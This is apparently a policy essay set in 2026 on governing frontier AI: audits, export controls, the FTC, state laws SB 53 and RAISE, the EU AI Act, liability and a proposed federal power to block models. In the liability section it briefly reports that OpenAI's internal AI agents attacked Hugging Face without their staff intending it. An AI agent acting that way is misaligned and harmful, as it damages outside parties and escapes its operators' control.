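Each company will write the standards it is audited against, and its auditor will arrive up to a month before those standards exist. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The last commitment is only to "aim" for a meeting. Still, the dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, and a company that cannot name one will have broken a specific promise.

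The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish some broken promises, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company would be taking a legal risk if it advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned, but not if it hired a timid auditor and said so truthfully.

### What governments can block now

No American law requires a developer to get permission before it trains, uses or releases a frontier model. The government has to adapt powers that Congress created for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists five as the most promising: the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's authority to protect consumers. Antitrust law and foreign investment review look less useful.

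The Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers and export controls are poorly suited to stopping or reversing a decision to train, use or release a model. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports on large training runs, but the requirement did not block those runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and they can treat showing it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The June order against Anthropic applied this rule to the company's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as customer access, but American staff could still use the models for research.

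| Authority | Power over a release | Power over internal use | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Can cut off foreign users | Can cut off foreign staff | Yes |
| FTC | Can act against deceptive or unfair practices | Little, unless consumers are affected | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Fines, but no power to block | Fines for breaking the company's own framework | Since 1 January 2026 |
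| New York, RAISE Act | Fines, but no power to block | Fines, under similar duties | From 1 January 2027 |
| European Commission, AI Act | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Little, if the model is not on the EU market | Act sets 2 August 2026 as the start |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act dropped that ban.

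The European Commission has the clearest power over releases. It can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal there, though a company that lost such a large market might change the model everywhere. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act.

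The Commission's powers under the act depend on a model being on the EU market. If an American company trains a model in the United States and uses it only for its own research, the Commission has almost no power over it. Withholding a model from the public would therefore also take it out of reach of the regulator with the strongest power to stop it. The Commission could have ordered OpenAI to withdraw Astra after its launch in September, but it could hardly have ordered the company to stop using the model in August, before the launch.

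### Liability for harm

Courts usually become involved after something has gone wrong. A judge can forbid an activity in advance, but the person asking must show that serious harm is likely, and outsiders rarely have such evidence about a model they cannot examine.

People harmed by AI can sue for negligence or, in some cases, for a defective product. American courts are still deciding how far product liability applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed over her son's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

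Laws against hacking are hard to apply to harm from internal use, because they generally require someone to have broken in intentionally, and OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim would probably fit better, since the company ran the agents and could have contained them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 helps such claimants by barring a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

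The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is stricter. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of personal data. Businesses cannot claim under it, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

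Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful before anyone is hurt, but this incentive weakens as the possible damage grows beyond what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $10 billion because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. If they expect to earn $20 billion from the release, they gain on average by going ahead, even though the public loses on average. This is a good reason for someone to have the power to stop a release in advance.

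### Amodei's proposal for a power to block models

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress give the government power to block commercial releases, training and internal deployments that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". He said the government should exercise that power through a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Anthropic learned from the unexplained June order what can happen without one. An official could also use such a power to punish a company for its politics or to favour a competitor. The headline of Hoffman and colleagues' report on Anthropic's share offering included "Trump risk". A company that expects unfair treatment has a reason to tell officials as little as the law allows, which would make it harder for them to decide well.

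Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project that a better process will not remove the disputes, because nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model well enough for officials and companies to agree on it. He admits that the power has "many huge problems", but still supports it over trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

Both points are right, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its critical threshold. If the law required the company to show that a model was below the threshold, the government could have blocked Astra until the evidence improved. If officials had to prove that Astra was above it, they would probably have failed, and the release could have gone ahead on the same evidence. If a law refers only to "unacceptable risk", whoever applies it first has to decide which side bears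 the burden.

One way to limit abuse would be to let an agency block a model immediately, but only for 14 days and only if it gave the company written reasons. To extend the order, the agency would have to persuade a judge, who could read secret evidence in private. Under such a rule, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to give Anthropic its reasons that day. To keep the controls in place until 30 June, when they actually ended, it would have had to persuade a judge by 26 June.

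The same procedure would suit internal use less well. Customers complain at once when a public model disappears, which puts pressure on officials to justify their decision. Few people outside the company would notice if officials ordered it to stop using an internal model, or if they failed to. The agency would also depend on the disclosure rules to learn that the model existed. And although a company can withdraw a product within hours, it cannot undo research it has already done with a model. The case for acting before use begins is therefore stronger for internal models than for public ones.

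### Whether federal law should override state law

A federal power to block models could exist alongside state laws or replace them. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. It could also cancel state rules without replacing them.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have failed so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that directs agencies to withhold some funding from states that keep them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overturns it. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a national standard that would override burdensome state laws, but Congress has not enacted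 it.

Supporters of a federal ceiling on state rules argue that companies train one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. They add that national security and relations with China are federal matters, and that one large state should not set policy for everyone. The argument about 50 sets of rules is fairly weak at present, because New York amended its law to resemble California's, but it will become stronger as more states legislate. The other arguments are more persuasive against letting states block models than against anything in SB 53, because if each state could halt a training run, the strictest one would decide for the country.

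People who want federal law to set a floor rather than a ceiling reply that states acted while Congress did not, and that a ceiling would keep states from responding to new dangers until Congress next agreed on a bill. Amodei now takes this side in most areas. The breadth of a federal override matters as much as the principle, because a broad one could cancel California's reporting rules and its protection for staff, who would not notice the loss until they needed that protection.

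SB 53 contains a possible compromise. If California judges that federal incident reporting rules are at least as strict as its own, a developer can comply with the state's rule by following the federal one. Companies would then file one report instead of two. Congress could apply the same test to other duties and override a state requirement only where a federal one was at least as strict.
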